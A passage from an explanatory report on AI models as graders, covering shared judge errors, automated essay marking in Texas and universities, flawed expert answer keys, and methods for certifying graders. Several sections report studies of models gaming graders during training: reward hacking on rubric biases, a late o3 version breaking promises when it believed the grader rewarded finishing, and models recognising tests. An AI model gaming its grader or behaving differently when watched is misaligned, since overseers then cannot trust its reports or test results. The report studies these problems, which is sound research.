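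*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result with nine somewhat older models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent graders would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, and some items were ambiguous, so a few of these errors may be defensible readings. But on a test with definite answers, the nine votes were worth only 2.0. Kohli estimates that ordinary human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the sentences from the first test, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

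Ignoring shared errors also makes results look more certain than they are. Ten graders who vote on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on each pair largely repeat each other. In samples of this size, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference between two sets of answers 79% of the time when they counted every vote as separate evidence, and 52% of the time when they counted each pair once.

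### Grades as a training target

All these biases matter more when developers train a model to earn high grades. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grade as the sum of true quality, bias and random error. It explains that the model being trained earns reward for whatever the grader overrates, just as it does for real quality, and that what the grader overrates is often easier to produce.

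Suppose a grader adds 2 points out of 10 whenever an answer includes a claim that it is correct, and 3% of answers include one. The average grade is then 0.06 points too high, which a comparison with experts would hardly detect. If training teaches the model writing the answers to include this claim in 90% of them, the average is 1.8 points too high, although the answers are no better. The earlier comparison was accurate only for the old answers.

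In practice, models sometimes give answers credit for merely claiming to be correct. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a trained model's answers had an average rubric score of 0.83, which fell to 0.42 when a model regraded them under instructions to give no credit for such claims. Some of the drop may have come from the stricter prompt, which could lower the scores of honest answers too.

A second, stronger grader can catch the problem by scoring the same answers throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a constant bias shifts all of a grader's scores by the same amount, so it cannot make one grader's scores rise while the other's fall. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained on a small grader's scores did increasingly well with that grader, while their scores from a much larger model dropped sharply. Using graders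 that reasoned before deciding delayed the decline and made it milder, but did not prevent it.

Checking one model's grades with a second model helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhou (2026) in which models trained on school mathematics passed a grader's checks more and more often while their accuracy stayed flat. Graders from other model families accepted the same wrong answers. Correct answers or experts, where available, are a safer check than another model.

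Training against a grader can still bring real gains. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a rubric based on expert guidance slightly improved a system that answers questions from documents, by about one point out of 100, and two graders that played no part in the training confirmed the improvement. Using several graders can also help. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, found that training on the average of several graders' scores did no better than training on the best single grader. Giving more weight to confident graders, and skipping answers on which the graders disagreed, did better than any single grader.

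A trained model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of training, before any safety training. A model that aims for high grades behaves like one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish the two aims, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

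| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader rewarded. On questions of coding style, too, later versions favoured the grader's preferences more over those of users or developers, though the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points.

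A model of this kind can reason about what a grader is likely to reward, so it can find the grader's weak points without trial and error. Its good behaviour under grading is also weak evidence of how it will behave when it believes that nobody is grading, or that the grader wants something else. Anyone who trains on a model's grades therefore needs experts to grade fresh samples of the trained model's work, blind, as training goes on. The figures do not carry over directly to models in use, because o3 is no longer a leading model and these versions lacked the safety training that a released model gets.

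## Automated marking of student work

Machines have marked student essays for longer than they have done most other expert grading. Systems in use also provide evidence that studies rarely do, because candidates have a reason to game the grader, schools appeal against low scores, and the questions and pupils change every year. But nobody controls which scripts schools appeal or which candidates try to game the grader, so this evidence is harder to interpret than evidence from a controlled experiment.

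### Early essay graders and their acceptance rules

In 1966, the American educational psychologist Ellis Page described a computer program, later known as Project Essay Grade, that graded school essays. It measured simple features, such as an essay's length and the number of commas, and weighted them to predict human marks as closely as possible. Page used these features as stand-ins for qualities like fluency, which a program could not measure.

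In 1999, the US testing organisation ETS began using a program called e-rater to mark essays on the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. A person and e-rater each marked every essay, and a second person marked it if the two scores differed by more than a point. The program therefore replaced one of two human markers.

Testing bodies later developed explicit rules for accepting such programs. David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of ETS published the best-known version in 2012:

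| What the rule covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa between program and people | At least 0.70 |
| Drop in weighted kappa compared with two people | At most 0.10 |
| Difference in average marks | At most 0.15 standard deviations |
| The same difference within each group of candidates | At most 0.10 standard deviations |

Each rule detects problems the others can miss. Suppose human marks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a program gives every essay one point more than people do. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, is still 0.82, but the averages differ by 0.67 standard deviations, more than four times the limit.

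These rules are still the most explicit standard for replacing human graders. They set in advance how much agreement is enough, how far it may fall below agreement between humans and how far the average mark may shift, and they require a check on each group of candidates. In most of the medical and legal studies described earlier, researchers measured agreement first and then argued about whether it was high enough. However, the rules treat human marks as correct and make no allowance for sampling error, which matters a great deal with 50 essays, though hardly at all with 30,000.

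### Fluent nonsense

The acceptance rules don't protect against gaming, because the essays in a validation sample are nearly all honest attempts. In 2001, ETS researchers invited outsiders to write essays that would fool e-rater. One repeated a few paragraphs over and over and got the top mark. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that generated grammatical but meaningless essays from up to three keywords. Commercial scoring programs gave some of these essays high marks.

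The essay-marking programs rewarded length, rare words and complex sentences. These features tend to go with good writing when candidates aren't trying to game the program, so the programs' marks agreed well with those of human markers. But a candidate who knows what the program measures can produce these features without writing well.

### Machine scoring in Texas

Texas runs one of the largest current automated marking systems for its STAAR school tests. Since December 2023, a scoring engine has marked most of the written answers. The engine uses statistical models of features such as grammar, sentence variety and meaning, not a large language model, so the Texas system is better evidence on how to organise machine marking than on how well the newest models mark.

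The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers about 9.7 million answers to reading and writing questions. The engine scored all of them, and people then scored 28%, for one of three reasons:

- **Random check (about 10% of answers).** These show how well the engine is doing on ordinary work.
- **Low confidence (16%).** A separate model predicts whether the engine's score will match a person's, and the least certain answers go to people.
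- **Unusual answers (2%).** These include answers full of unknown words and essays with surprising scores.

The human scorers don't see the engine's score, and their score is final. The random check also guards against drift. According to The Austin Chronicle, if the engine's scores no longer match human scores well enough, the agency pauses scoring, rebuilds the engine and rescores the affected answers.

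The next table shows how often two scores for a short answer were identical.

| Short answers | Two people | Engine and final human score |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| Low confidence | 78.9% | 72.5% |

Human graders also agreed with each other less on the low-confidence answers, but the engine's agreement with the graders fell much more. The confidence model therefore finds answers that the engine scores badly.

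Every question met the agency's limits on the full random sample, but about a quarter of the short answers in that sample had also been used to build the engine. On answers not used to build it, one of the 16 short-answer questions failed. For that question, the engine matched the human score 77.0% of the time, while two people matched each other 84.1% of the time. The gap of 7.1 points exceeded the agency's limit of 5.25.

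The agency also compared scores by sex, ethnicity, poverty and whether pupils were still learning English. For each type of question, the engine's average was within 0.05 standard deviations of the human average in every group. On one of the eight two-point questions, the engine missed the limit on agreement for boys and for English learners. These checks can reveal bias that the engine adds, but not bias it learned from human scorers.

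Some answers get a zero without any person seeing them, including essays of eight words or fewer and essays that copy at least 80% of their text from the exam paper. Such rules gave a zero to about 10% of all essays and 16% of third-grade essays. One rule catches text that repeats itself, the trick that once fooled e-rater. A check for unknown words catches gibberish, and people gave a zero to at least 97% of the answers it flagged. Both checks could miss fluent nonsense made of ordinary words.

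### Disputes over rescoring

Texas schools and parents can ask for a person to rescore a test. Requests to rescore reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarises a Texas Tribune report. In 2026, rescoring raised more than 13,300 scores, or about 21% of those submitted.

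The increases are weaker evidence against the engine than they look, because two human scorers would also produce many. Two people gave different marks for ideas on 31% to 40% of the 2024 essays. If half of those differences were upward, a second reading would raise the mark for 16% to 20% of essays, even when a person had done the first. Rescoring can't lower a score in Texas, so downward differences don't appear in the figures. Districts also tend to submit the tests whose scores they think are most likely to go up.

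People had originally given 42% of the scores that rose in 2026, although they score only about a quarter of all answers, so the increases were not all corrections to the engine's scores. The figure doesn't prove that the engine is better, because the rescoring requests were not a random sample and people get the harder answers.

In 2025, Dallas submitted about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85% came back with higher scores, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Ordinary disagreement between markers is unlikely to produce such large and frequent increases, even in tests that districts had selected.

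The random check could show whether the engine was too harsh, because schools don't choose which answers are checked and human scores can be lower or higher than the engine's. The spring 2024 check found no large bias against third-graders. On average, the engine scored their grammar and spelling 0.10 standard deviations lower than people did, and one of their short answers 0.13 higher. The same figures for 2025 would be the best evidence on the Dallas complaint.

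A group of districts sued the state in 2024, partly over machine scoring, and lost in July 2025. The chief justice wrote that rescoring can show whether the scoring engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

Test scores have serious consequences for pupils and schools. At one Dallas high school, rescoring 59 tests moved seven pupils from a fail to a pass, and some of them no longer had to take remedial English. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) reports that about a dozen districts received better official ratings in September 2026 after rescoring. The state can take over districts with poor results. Access to appeals is also unequal, because a request costs $50 if the score doesn't change. The Dallas school's principal said few of its families would risk the money, so its pupils depended on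 the district to pay.

### University essays

University essays are longer than school answers and require more knowledge of the subject. The University of Cambridge's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, describes OpRaise, a project that tested large language models on marking these essays. At three British universities, 125 psychology students volunteered 761 essays that examiners had already marked. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash marked the essays again from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the three marks for each essay, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

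British degrees have classes, such as a First for marks of 70 or more and an Upper Second for marks in the 60s. The table shows how closely the combined marks matched those of the examiners.

| | Cambridge | Nottingham | Manchester Metropolitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 133 | 172 | 456 |
| Same degree class | 63% | 53% | 35% |
| Average difference, in marks | 5.2 | 5.2 | 8.3 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
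| Rank correlation | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Over all 761 essays, the models gave the same class about 44% of the time. The results may be slightly inflated, because they include the 153 essays that the researchers used to choose the best of 27 prompts for each model.

All three weighted kappas are below the 0.70 that testing bodies require. The researchers note that two human markers of essays often agree only moderately too, and that the Cambridge figure is close to what they would expect from two people. But they had only one official mark per essay, so they could not measure how far agreement between AI and human markers fell below agreement between two humans on the same essays. The differences between universities may also reflect the type of work. Student Voice AI's *Cambridge AI marking study finds gaps in agreement with human grades* (2026) notes that the Cambridge essays came from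 supervised exams, Manchester Metropolitan's were coursework, and Nottingham's were a mixture.

The models agreed with one another more closely than with the examiners, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for every pair of models. They also gave higher marks to essays with more words, a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences. These effects were fairly small, but the same features had almost no relation to the examiners' marks.

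The models' marks were closer to the middle than the examiners'. On average, the models gave several points less to essays that examiners had marked at 75, and several points more to essays that examiners had marked at 50. The spread of the models' marks was 0.47 to 0.82 times that of the examiners' marks, depending on the model and university.

Even a perfect grader would show some of this effect. Among essays with a human mark of 75, more will have had a generous examiner than a harsh one, so their true quality is on average a little lower. If two examiners' marks would correlate at 0.6 and their errors are random, a perfect grader's marks would spread only √0.6 ≈ 0.77 times as widely as an examiner's. The highest figure in the study, 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham, therefore doesn't indicate a fault. Random errors of that size can't fully explain the lowest, 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge.

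*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger compression when two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant, marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. For each extra mark from the examiner, the models' predicted mark rose by only 0.038, compared with 0.6 for a perfect grader in the example above. An essay with a human mark of 50 would get about 66 from the models, and one with a human mark of 80 would get about 67.

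Depending on the model and prompt, the average overall mark was between 3.6 points below and 7.3 points above the examiners' average of 66.1. Marks for single essays differed by as much as 24 points, so comparing averages hid most of the disagreement. Showing the models examples of human marks, with or without feedback, helped only modestly and inconsistently. Both models were fairly consistent when they marked the same essay again, so repeating the marking would not have revealed the disagreement.

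Each bioscience essay had only one human marker, and neither model is among the strongest now available. OpRaise used stronger models and still found too little agreement to recommend them as markers. Its focus groups and advisers also wanted people to keep making the final decision on marks, however accurate the models become.

### AI judges in comparative judgement

No More Marking, a British company that assesses school writing, reports much better results with comparative judgement, a form of pairwise comparison. After many comparisons, software places all the pieces of writing on one scale. A common formula for the chance that piece A beats piece B is

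1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the positions of the two pieces on the scale. If A is one unit higher, it should win 73% of the time, and if it is two units higher, 88%. The software finds the positions that best fit all the verdicts.

No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* explains that the company first asked language models to mark scripts directly, then switched to having them compare scripts. Models now make 90% of the judgements and people make 10%, which is enough for people to see each piece twice. In April 2026, a year into this approach, Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment* reported that the models agreed with human judges on 82% to 83% of comparisons of creative writing, while two people agreed on about 85%. Christodoulou and Wheadon are senior staff at the company, which sells the service.

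Comparing pairs could explain part of the improvement because the model doesn't have to use a scale of marks. Suppose three essays deserve 50, 65 and 80, and a model gives them 62, 66 and 69. Two of the marks are wrong by more than 10 points, but the order is right, so the model would choose the better essay in every pair. Harshness and compression, two of the main faults in the university studies, don't matter if the model only has to make that choice.

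The method also averages out random errors, though not a consistent preference for long essays. If humans judge each piece twice and this makes up 10% of its comparisons, the piece appears in about 20 comparisons, so one wrong judgement has little effect.

Some of the apparent improvement comes from the measure. Guessing gives 50% agreement on pairs, but less on the university figures, which count exact matches among five classes. The OpRaise rank correlations can be converted to agreement on pairs if marks are roughly normally distributed. A rank correlation of 0.65 then means that the models and examiners would put about 73% of random pairs in the same order. The equivalent figures are 67% for Nottingham and 62% for Manchester Metropolitan. These are still below 82%, but the gap is smaller than it first appears. It may also reflect the work being marked, because children's stories vary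 a great deal in quality and need less specialist knowledge to judge than psychology essays.

The model could also be making roughly a third more mistakes than a person, even though 82–83% agreement is close to 85%. If people make independent errors and agree with each other on 85% of pairs, each is right about 92% of the time. A model that agrees with them on 82.5% of pairs is right about 89% of the time.

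According to No More Marking's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, human error caused all the really big disagreements between human and AI judges in nearly 200,000 pieces of writing. Some judges, for instance, had pressed the wrong button or been put off by bad handwriting. This is plausible, but the company's own staff decided who was right. Blind adjudication by outside experts would be more convincing, and it would also need to cover smaller disagreements, where a model's consistent biases are more likely to appear.

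The company also ran a check that doesn't depend on agreement between people and models. It split schools between human and AI judges and followed the same children from one assessment to the next. The correlation between children's results on successive assessments was similar in both groups. If the AI judges had chosen at random, the correlation would have been much lower. But a judge that preferred long essays could also do well on this check, because children who write a lot in one session probably do so in the next.

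Christodoulou has looked for ways to trick the AI judges into giving undeserved top marks and found none. The company plans systematic attacks but has not run them yet, and it acknowledges that the models struggle with unusual answers. It also wants to find out whether teaching will change once teachers and pupils know that AI is judging the writing.

A ranking must still be converted into grades. The exam board AQA notes in *Could comparative judgement replace traditional exam marking?* that examiners can include scripts that represent each grade boundary. People therefore still decide what standard of work earns a pass.

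To test the method directly, researchers would have the same models mark university essays one at a time and also judge the same essays in pairs. Several examiners would mark the essays blind, and the researchers would compare both sets of model results with the examiners' marks.

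## Testing for expert proficiency when the experts may be wrong

Studies that compare a model with experts usually treat the experts' grades as correct. Suppose a panel grades 100 pass-or-fail items and gets 90 right. A perfect grader would agree with the panel on only those 90, so it would appear worse than a grader that copied all 100 of the panel's grades, including the mistakes. Agreement with experts therefore cannot show that a model grades better than they do, and choosing or training graders by agreement rewards copying the experts' mistakes.

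### Errors in expert answer keys

An exam question's answer key serves the same purpose as a gold label, but it is easier to check because the question should have one answer. Recent checks have found many errors in answer keys written by experts.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from leading physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right. Its score looked lower at first because several of its correct answers differed from the key. When the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution matched Astra's. Because the experts rechecked only answers that differed from the key, they could not find an error that Astra and an expert had both made.

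Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that experts wrote to test AI systems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review the 98 HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. The reviewers blamed the question or its key for 86 of the failures, the automatic grader for 4 and the model for only 8. In one case, the key gave −√2 for a ratio of two quantities that cannot be negative, and the model's answer, 2 − √2, was right.

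The model was not necessarily right in all 86 cases, because some questions were ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption. The reviewers also saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have influenced them. Two people reviewed 84 of the questions and disagreed on 24. In 13 of those disputes, one blamed the question or key and the other blamed the model. A third review settled each dispute.

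After the 86 questions were dropped, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Dropping them is enough to explain the rise. If the model scored nothing on those questions, its correct answers would make up 47% of the original 202 questions and about 82% of the remaining 116. Nobody reviewed the 104 questions that the model had passed, where the answer key may sometimes be wrong too. On two other physics tests, experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, which gives a better idea of how common faults are. They found faults in 30 of 50 questions on one test and 21 of 56 on the other.

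Estimates of HLE's error rate depend on what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had a wrong or physically impossible reference answer. The research company FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The article adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Humanity's Last Exam* that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers overall.

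The largest review, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered all 2,500 questions. It accepted 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some corrections changed only the explanation. On questions where the wording or the answer changed, models' scores rose by 30 to 40 points. Experts made the final decisions, but models helped find errors and propose repairs, so the new answer key may be biased towards answers that models tend to give.

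Mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, another hard test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update a month later addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Experts' grades for essays or legal opinions are probably no more reliable than these answer keys, and errors in the grades are harder to find because no calculation can expose them.

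### Planted flaws and cases settled later

Researchers can test a grader without relying on experts' grades by using work whose quality is known for another reason. For example, they can take sound work and insert a flaw that changes the grade it deserves, as the studies of olympiad solutions and health answers did. They also need to include unaltered sound work, because a grader that fails everything would catch every flaw.

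Planting flaws in a sound paper is a good test only if the paper really was sound and the planted flaws resemble real ones. People tend to plant local flaws, such as a reversed sign or a false citation, while a weak paper may have a poor design throughout. An inserted sentence can also stand out by its style. The number of planted flaws limits how much a good result shows. A grader that catches all 60 could still miss up to about 5% of flaws of that kind.

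In other cases, a later result serves as the answer key. A model can grade a study before anyone has tried to replicate it, or a proof before anyone has written it in a form that a computer can check. But a replication tests whether a finding holds, not whether the study was good, and one with 80% power will miss a real effect one time in five. A computer check can establish that a theorem is true even if the prose proof has a gap, and someone must confirm that the formal statement means the same as the prose.

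The model may also have read the outcome during training. Chandra and colleagues found that most AI agents did about as well without web access as with it, and they conclude that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Only results published after a model's training are safe to use. Few studies are replicated and few proofs are formalised, so those that are may not be typical of the work the model will grade.

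### Blind adjudication of disagreements

Adjudication can test a model against an expert. Suppose an expert and a model each grade 200 answers as pass or fail, and they disagree on 40. Adjudicators who don't know which grade is the model's side with the model on 24 and with the expert on 16. The model therefore seems to be right on 8 more answers than the expert, a lead of 4 percentage points in accuracy.

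This is weak evidence that the model is better. If the two were equally accurate, each dispute would be a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 27% of the time (two-sided p ≈ 0.27). The model would have to win at least 27 of the 40 disputes for a significant result. If it kept winning 60% of them, reaching significance would take about 110 disputes, or 550 answers in all.

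The same 200 answers do support the weaker claim that the model is no more than 5 points worse than the expert. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 points worse to 10 points better, so the model would pass a non-inferiority test if the 5-point margin had been fixed in advance.

This assumes that the adjudicators are right. Their random mistakes move the split closer to even, which can make a poor model look acceptable. Suppose the model is right in only 8 of the 40 disputes, which makes it 12 points worse than the expert. If the adjudicators decide correctly 70% of the time, they will side with the model in about 15 disputes, and it will appear only 5 points worse.

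Adjudicators with the same training as the expert may also repeat the expert's mistakes. Showing them both graders' reasons can help, since the physicists found their errors only after comparing their answers with conflicting ones. But a fluent explanation can persuade an adjudicator of a wrong grade, and its style can reveal that a model wrote it. A reasonable compromise is for adjudicators to grade the work on their own first, then read both graders' reasons in the same plain format. If there are more than two possible grades, adjudicators also need to be able to mark both graders wrong.

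The 160 agreements need checking as well, because they contain any errors that the model and the expert share. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) shows that a search for disagreements can miss many errors. Software flagged suspicious labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by comparing the labels with a model's predictions. Experts then checked a sample of the photographs that the software had not flagged and found that about 16% were mislabelled. Since 89% of the photographs had not been flagged, the search missed errors in about 14% of the whole collection.

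Suppose the adjudicators check a random 40 of the 160 agreements and find 2 wrong. The best estimate is 8 shared errors among the 160, but anything from 2 to about 24 is plausible.

| Shared errors among the 160 agreements | Model is right | Expert is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 88% |
| 8 | 88% | 84% |
| 24 | 80% | 76% |

The difference is always 4 points, because a shared error counts against both graders. The audit is therefore needed to measure how good each grader is, but not to determine which is better. The adjudicators should receive the audited agreements mixed in with the disputes, because they might look less carefully at an item if they knew that both graders had agreed on it.

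### Estimating accuracy without a key

Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how accurate graders are from their grades alone. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979. It treats the correct grades as unknown and estimates the error rates that best explain how the graders agree and disagree.

A simple version shows how this is possible. Suppose three graders are each equally accurate on good and bad work, and their errors are independent. If graders 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the rate a₁₂ at which they agree satisfies

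2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give similar equations, and together they determine the accuracy of grader 1:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1) × (2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose an expert agrees with model A on 74% of items and with model B on 66%, while the two models agree with each other on 62%. If p₁ is the probability that the expert is right, then (2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the expert is right 90% of the time. This calculation doesn't require an answer key, but it assumes that the graders do better than chance and make independent errors.

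Now suppose the models make many of the same mistakes. Their accuracy is unchanged, but they agree with each other on 80% of items instead of 62%.

| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when the models share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The method now ranks the expert last because it counts the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy, which makes the expert's correct grades look like mistakes.

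In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two graders are enough to estimate error rates without known correct grades, if both grade two sets of work with different shares of good items. Each set yields three independent figures, six in all, to match the six unknowns: each grader's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of good work in each set. The method assumes that the graders' errors are independent and that each grader's error rates are the same on both sets.

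Models' errors are far from independent. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that models share training data, benchmarks and methods, so their errors may be related in any way. In that case, their votes only narrow the possible error rates to a range. In Kohli's study of nine model graders, all nine were wrong on 51 items. When every grader gives the same wrong label, no weighting of their votes can recover the right one.

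Running one model several times doesn't provide independent graders either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated judgements of the same item for every model and prompt it examined. Treating the runs as independent biased the estimates and made them look too precise. The paper addresses this by adding a parameter for the correlation between runs.

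*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) asks only for evidence that a model is more accurate than the average person on a panel. It proves that the average person's accuracy is at most the square root of the panel's average agreement rate, counting each person's agreement with themselves as 100%. It also proves that the model is right at least as often as it agrees with the majority vote, provided that it does not tend to repeat the majority's mistakes. If the model's rate of agreement with the majority vote is higher than that square root, the model is more accurate than the average panel member.

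In the earlier example, three experts are each right 85% of the time and agree with each other on 74.5% of items. The upper limit on their accuracy is √0.83, or 91%. A perfect model would agree with their majority on 94% of items and pass, but the gap is so small that the method would need more than 5,000 items to establish it with 95% confidence. The assumption about the majority's mistakes is also the thing in doubt. A model that copied the majority would agree with it every time, and the method would score it as perfectly accurate.

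### Judging graders by consistency and discrimination

Another approach ignores correctness and asks whether a grader behaves like an expert. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed that experts should give different grades to work of different quality and the same grade to the same work. Building on an idea of the statistician William Cochran, they combined the two into the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index:

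CWS = variation between different pieces of work / variation between repeated grades of the same piece

Suppose two examiners each mark three essays twice.

| | Essay 1 | Essay 2 | Essay 3 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 50, 54 | 58, 62 | 72, 76 | 31 |
| Examiner B | 56, 64 | 60, 68 | 64, 72 | 1 |

For each examiner, the top figure is the variance of the three average marks, multiplied by 2 because each essay was marked twice. The bottom figure is the average variance of the repeated marks. Examiner A's figures are 248 and 8, and examiner B's are both 32. B's marks differ between essays no more than one would expect from B's inconsistency.

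A low score is a good reason to doubt a grader, and you can calculate it without an answer key, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the grader is an expert. A program that gave one mark for every 20 words would tell essays apart and always give the same essay the same mark, so its index would be infinite. Many models run at temperature 0 would also score very high, even those with a strong position bias, such as Qwen 3 8B. The index is more useful for models if the repeats vary something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers or the formatting, though a grader that is consistently wrong can still pass.

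### Sandwiching

In sandwiching, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts work with a model to try to reach expert-level answers without expert help, and experts assess the results only at the end. It suits tasks on which a model has more knowledge than non-experts but experts can still check the result. In an early trial, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question an unreliable chatbot answered hard questions better than the chatbot alone or people without it.

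Non-experts could use a model to mark legal opinions, for example by asking it to defend each mark and checking its citations. Lawyers would mark the same opinions blind. If the two sets of marks are equally accurate, non-experts could use the procedure where lawyers are scarce.

Sandwiching assumes that the experts' final check is right and that a procedure that works on cases they can check will also work on harder ones. A model that gives non-experts convincing but false explanations might do so mainly on those harder cases, where nobody would notice. The method also fails when the model is better than the experts, which Chandra and colleagues think may already be true of some models for concrete calculations in physics. If the procedure's answer differed from the expert's on such a calculation, the expert could well be wrong, and someone would have to adjudicate.

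### The circularity objection

All of these methods either need experts at some point or rely on an assumption that only experts could check. The circularity objection is that certifying a model requires the experts it is meant to replace.

The usual reply is that certification costs less than grading and is paid for only once. The plan at the end of this section needs about 1,100 expert grades, compared with 30,000 for marking a whole year's answers. But certification doesn't save money when there is little to grade. A department with 300 theses a year would spend more on certifying a model than on marking the theses. The reply also fails when each grade is very expensive, as in *PaperBench*, where grading a single replication took tens of hours.

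The weaker part of the reply is the claim that this work is needed "only once." Companies replace their models several times a year, and certifying one version provides little evidence about the next. Repeating the 1,100 grades for four versions a year would amount to 15% of the marking. In practice, retesting takes less work, because a new version can grade the old test items and experts need to adjudicate only the new disagreements. But each reuse makes it more likely that someone has tuned the prompt to those items or that a new model has seen them in training.

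The work being graded changes too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a model grader's error rates can depend on the work it reads, so they cannot in general be carried over from one AI agent to another. In the German law study, for instance, certifying Gemini 3.1 Pro on human-written solutions would have missed its much greater leniency towards AI-written ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* recommends correcting a grader's results only where the expert labels cover the new kind of work, reporting a range otherwise, and continuously auditing random samples. The proposed procedure has not yet been run with live model graders.

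The objection therefore applies to a single certification, but not to a continuing one if there is enough work to spread the cost over.

Experts can sometimes certify a model that is better than they are, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. In the physics cases, experts who had made a mistake could recognise it once they saw a different answer. This may not extend to disagreements that experts cannot settle by checking, such as which research question is more interesting.

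Certification also depends on a future supply of experts. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their problems would have made good first projects for young researchers until recently, when a model became able to solve them. Similarly, if junior examiners stop marking because a model does it, fewer people will later be able to adjudicate.

### When the model recognises the test

A certificate means little if the model grades differently when tested. The simplest cause is that the model was trained on the test items and their gold labels and can repeat those labels. It might also recognise a test from planted flaws or a tidy set of 100 items, and then check each item more carefully than in routine work or give the grades the testers seem to want.

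Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83 and people reached 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing. Newer models may well do better. Recognizing a test matters only if behaviour changes with it. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest that it can, since whether a late training version of o3 broke a promise depended largely on what it believed its grader rewarded. The models in these experiments were doing tasks rather than grading other people's work, so the results don't establish that any model grader behaves this way.

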